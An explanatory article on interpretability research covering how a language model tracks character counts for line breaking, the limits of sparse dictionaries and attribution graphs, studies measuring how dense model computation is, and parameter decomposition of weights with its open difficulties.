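A circle shows in simplified form how a twist can measure distance. Let the current token represent its character count c as (cos ωc, sin ωc), and let an earlier line break represent the line width w in the same way. A head whose query-key weights rotate the count forward by d characters before comparing the two has the score

score = cos(ω(w − c − d)),

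which is highest when exactly d characters remain. The table gives the scores of two such heads if a full turn of the circle corresponds to 100 characters.

| Characters remaining | Head with d = 10 | Head with d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The head with d = 10 gives the same score for 5 and 15 remaining characters, but the other head distinguishes them. The heads produce the estimate together, so a researcher who studied only one would find a vague preference for line breaks at a certain distance.

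The model must then compare its estimates of the characters left in the line and the length of the next word. Adding the two numbers along one direction would give 8 both for a three-letter word with 5 characters left and for a five-letter word with 3 left, though only the first word fits. Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents the two estimates at right angles, so a flat boundary can separate the cases that need a line break from those that don't. They confirmed this account with causal interventions and also found "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the counting.

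A sparse dictionary reveals part of this. Gurnee and colleagues found families of latents that divide the curve into sections, and compared them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. The active latents indicate roughly how long the line is, but the dictionary doesn't show that the latents form a sequence or that they all represent the same quantity.

A dictionary also has no natural number of latents for the curve. On the circle, 12 evenly spaced latents, with one active at a time, leave up to 6.7 per cent of the vector's squared length unexplained. With 24 latents, the maximum falls to 1.7 per cent, so improving reconstruction means dividing a single two-dimensional object ever more finely. One angle defines the head's rotation, but expressing it between 12 latents on the query side and 12 on the key side takes 144 separate interaction weights. The binding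 subspaces of Lee and colleagues, which have up to ten dimensions, are another case where a small space seems a better unit than a single latent.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) trained small additions to a model's weights, either on line breaking itself or on different ways of representing the character count, with three training runs for each version.

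| Training target | Line-breaking error, in characters |
|---|---|
| Line breaking itself | 4.6 |
| Counts on an ideal helix | 7.3 |
| Predicting the count directly | 7.9 |
| Counts on an evenly spaced straight line | 8.4 |

The helix, a circle stretched along a count axis, did about one character better than the straight line but described the model's own curve poorly. For counts from 20 to 300, the fit to a fixed helix at layer 5 had an R² of 0.18 in the original model, 0.19 after training on line breaking, which produced the most accurate version, and 0.34 after training on the helix. Deleting the helix's three dimensions made little difference on narrower lines but increased the error on wider ones. The model may use a curve that resembles a helix only over short stretches, or other directions may carry much of the count.

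### Information gathered over many tokens

The character count also depends on every token since the last line break. A latent for "about 40 characters" has the same activation whether eight short words or five long ones produced the total, and is active only at the token where the total is available.

An attribution graph can in principle trace a total summed over many tokens to its sources, but pruning may remove them. Suppose a head attends equally to 50 tokens, 20 of which carry a latent for French with an activation of 1. The head writes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 at the current token. Each source supplies only 5 per cent of this, so a rule that drops links below 10 per cent would remove all 20 and leave the French latent at the current token with no apparent cause. Reconstruction errors at the source tokens have a similar effect, as in the multiple-choice example of Kamath and colleagues. Steering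 in that example had to cover a span of tokens, from the content of one option to the start of the next option's content.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives a detailed example of attention that collects information from many positions. The paper splits a model's weights into pieces. In the second attention layer, one query piece is important at almost every token, and one key piece at 16 per cent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common words such as "and". Together they make heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. One head attends mildly to boundaries in the very recent past, two attend a few tokens back, and another attends many tokens back.

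At the boundary tokens, the heads also read from fairly different parts of the residual stream, so the current token receives several kinds of information about several earlier boundaries. A dictionary at that token might contain only a latent for text inside brackets. The researchers suggest that the model uses the information to close brackets or to continue a list in the right format, but they did not trace what later layers do with it. Their evidence for the heads' behaviour comes from splitting the attention scores into contributions, and they did not run a deletion test.

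### How much of the model an output needs

If computation is this spread out, small circuits might explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. Two studies from the same group measured how much of a model is enough to reproduce its output and got very different figures.

Both treat the model as a graph with a separate link for what each head moves from one token to another, for each MLP step at a token, and for each residual connection. Starting from the final output, they select the links that carry the largest vectors, set all other links to zero and run the model again. They then compare the new output distribution with the original using half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

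*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, January 2026) reported that computation is generally dense. The researchers tested 13 models on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text. For OLMo2-7B, a graph with about 30 per cent of the links was enough to recover the most likely next token, and the error fell roughly in proportion to the number of links kept. In their view, this challenges the assumption that small circuits can explain most behaviour.

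A few months later, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova et al., 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including OLMo2-7B, and reported much smaller figures.

| Share of links kept | What the remaining graph reproduces |
|---|---|
| About 0.1% | The most likely token |
| About 1% | The top 40 to 60% of the probability mass |
| Above 1% | Slow improvement; going beyond 60% takes about ten times as many links |

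The later study doesn't discuss the difference, but most of it probably comes from the selection rule. In January, the researchers kept every connected link above a fixed size. Vectors in many models grow with depth, so a threshold low enough to include important early links can also admit many unimportant late ones. The newer rule measures each link relative to the others entering the same node and always adds the largest one available. The later study's texts were also about twice as long, which lowers the percentages somewhat because the number of attention links grows with the square of the length. Each figure shows only that a graph of a certain size is sufficient, so the smaller one is the better estimate of the minimum needed.

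Even a graph with only 0.1 per cent of a model's links may include a substantial share of its MLP steps. In Kervadec and colleagues' example, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has about 5 million links for a text of 100 tokens, and more than 99 per cent of them are attention links. In the smallest adequate graphs, only about half of the links are attention links, and about 20 per cent are MLP steps. If those proportions held in the example, a graph with 0.1 per cent of the links, or 5,000, would include almost a third of the MLP steps (about 1,000 of 3,200) but only about 0.05 per cent of the attention links. The share of MLP steps would be lower for shorter texts.

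The smallest adequate graphs consist mainly of links in early layers, and the graphs for two random texts share about half of their components. Later layers and more attention links then refine the probabilities. Uncertain predictions and rare words tend to need more links, although the correlation with uncertainty averages only 0.22. A circuit that predicts the right word may therefore leave out most of what determines the probabilities of other words.

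Kervadec and colleagues also ran the reverse test, deleting only the selected attention and MLP links. Removing fewer than 0.01 per cent of the links barely changed the output, as expected if other components can compensate, but larger deletions quickly damaged it. Both tests set links to zero, which can produce activations that never occur in the intact model. Since a link carries the whole output of a head or MLP layer, the results don't show how many latents an explanation would need.

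### Splitting weights instead of activations

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights, so it doesn't have to assume that one layer, one head or one direction in activation space is the right unit. The version in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere, writes each weight matrix as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

where each piece u_c v_cᵀ reads one direction and writes one direction, and Δ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. A matrix can have more pieces than dimensions, which leaves room for superposition. For every token, a second network assigns each piece an importance g_c between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply each piece by a factor m_c, which can take any value from g_c to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 has to stay, while one with an importance of 0 can be kept, weakened or deleted.

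Training minimises the change these factors cause in the model's output, plus penalties on the total importance, on pieces that are important too often, and on the size of Δ. The earlier *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) drew the factors at random. The new version also searches for the combinations of factors that change the output most.

Testing many combinations matters because two pieces may cancel out. If one adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, deleting only one changes the output, but deleting both does not. Both are part of the computation, and a test that only deletes all the "unimportant" pieces together could miss them. Testing many combinations also rules out a lookup table with a separate piece for every training example. Such a table would reproduce every output perfectly without explaining how the model computes them, but its pieces would interfere with one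 another when several were switched on.

#### One behaviour across several heads

The method's clearest result on attention is that one query piece and one key piece, both important at nearly every token, favour recent tokens in several heads of the test model's second layer. One head in that layer places about 60 per cent of its attention on the previous token, and earlier work would have called it the previous-token head. Deleting the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly. Deleting any other query piece in the layer had no distinguishable effect.

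These heads are not simply backups for one another. The researchers compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads read from and found little more overlap than between random matrices, and sometimes less. The model may use several heads because together they can copy more information from the previous token than a single 128-dimensional head can. The researchers call this evidence weak, but it shows why a computation spread over several heads need not be redundant.

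#### Size and accuracy

The test model has 67 million parameters, only 28 million of them outside the embeddings, but it is larger than any language model that earlier versions of the method had decomposed in full. The researchers split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use and an average of 205 were important at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 with random factors and to between 2.94 and 3.02 when the researchers kept only the important pieces. The important pieces alone still miss a good deal, since the original model had reached a loss in that last range after about 8 to 12 per cent of its training.

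At equal sparsity, the decomposition raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders did, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained and tested the methods on matching objectives. Its stability is a stronger point in its favour. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as the number available grew eightfold, whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

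Shabalin and Piotrowski found a related problem when they repeated transcoder training runs. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, latents that appeared in both runs accounted for 30 per cent of activity in a transcoder with 32,000 latents, but only 14 per cent in one with a million. Larger dictionaries evidently add many latents that depend on the training run, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that latents are the model's natural units.

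#### Open difficulties

The decomposition does not fully pass its own test. The table shows how far the output moves from the original (in KL divergence, where 0 means identical) when a search has more steps to find a damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces.

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A long search can thus destroy the model's predictions without touching anything the method labels important. The researchers don't think complete robustness is desirable, because an adversary can add up tiny, irrelevant effects from many unused pieces, but they have no rule for how much robustness is enough. This matters because the method is mainly meant to let explanations of single inputs be merged into an account of the whole model, and merging works only if the pieces needed for one input don't disturb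 the computation on another.

The researchers also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is. Some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was strongly positive or negative. Knowing which weights matter also doesn't explain how the pieces interact in the nonlinear parts of the model, such as the MLP neurons. The researchers have only preliminary results on this.

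The researchers try to reassemble mechanisms that span several weight matrices by grouping pieces that tend to be important at the same token. This grouping may never join an induction head's query and key pieces, because the query piece acts at the current token and the key piece acts at an earlier one.
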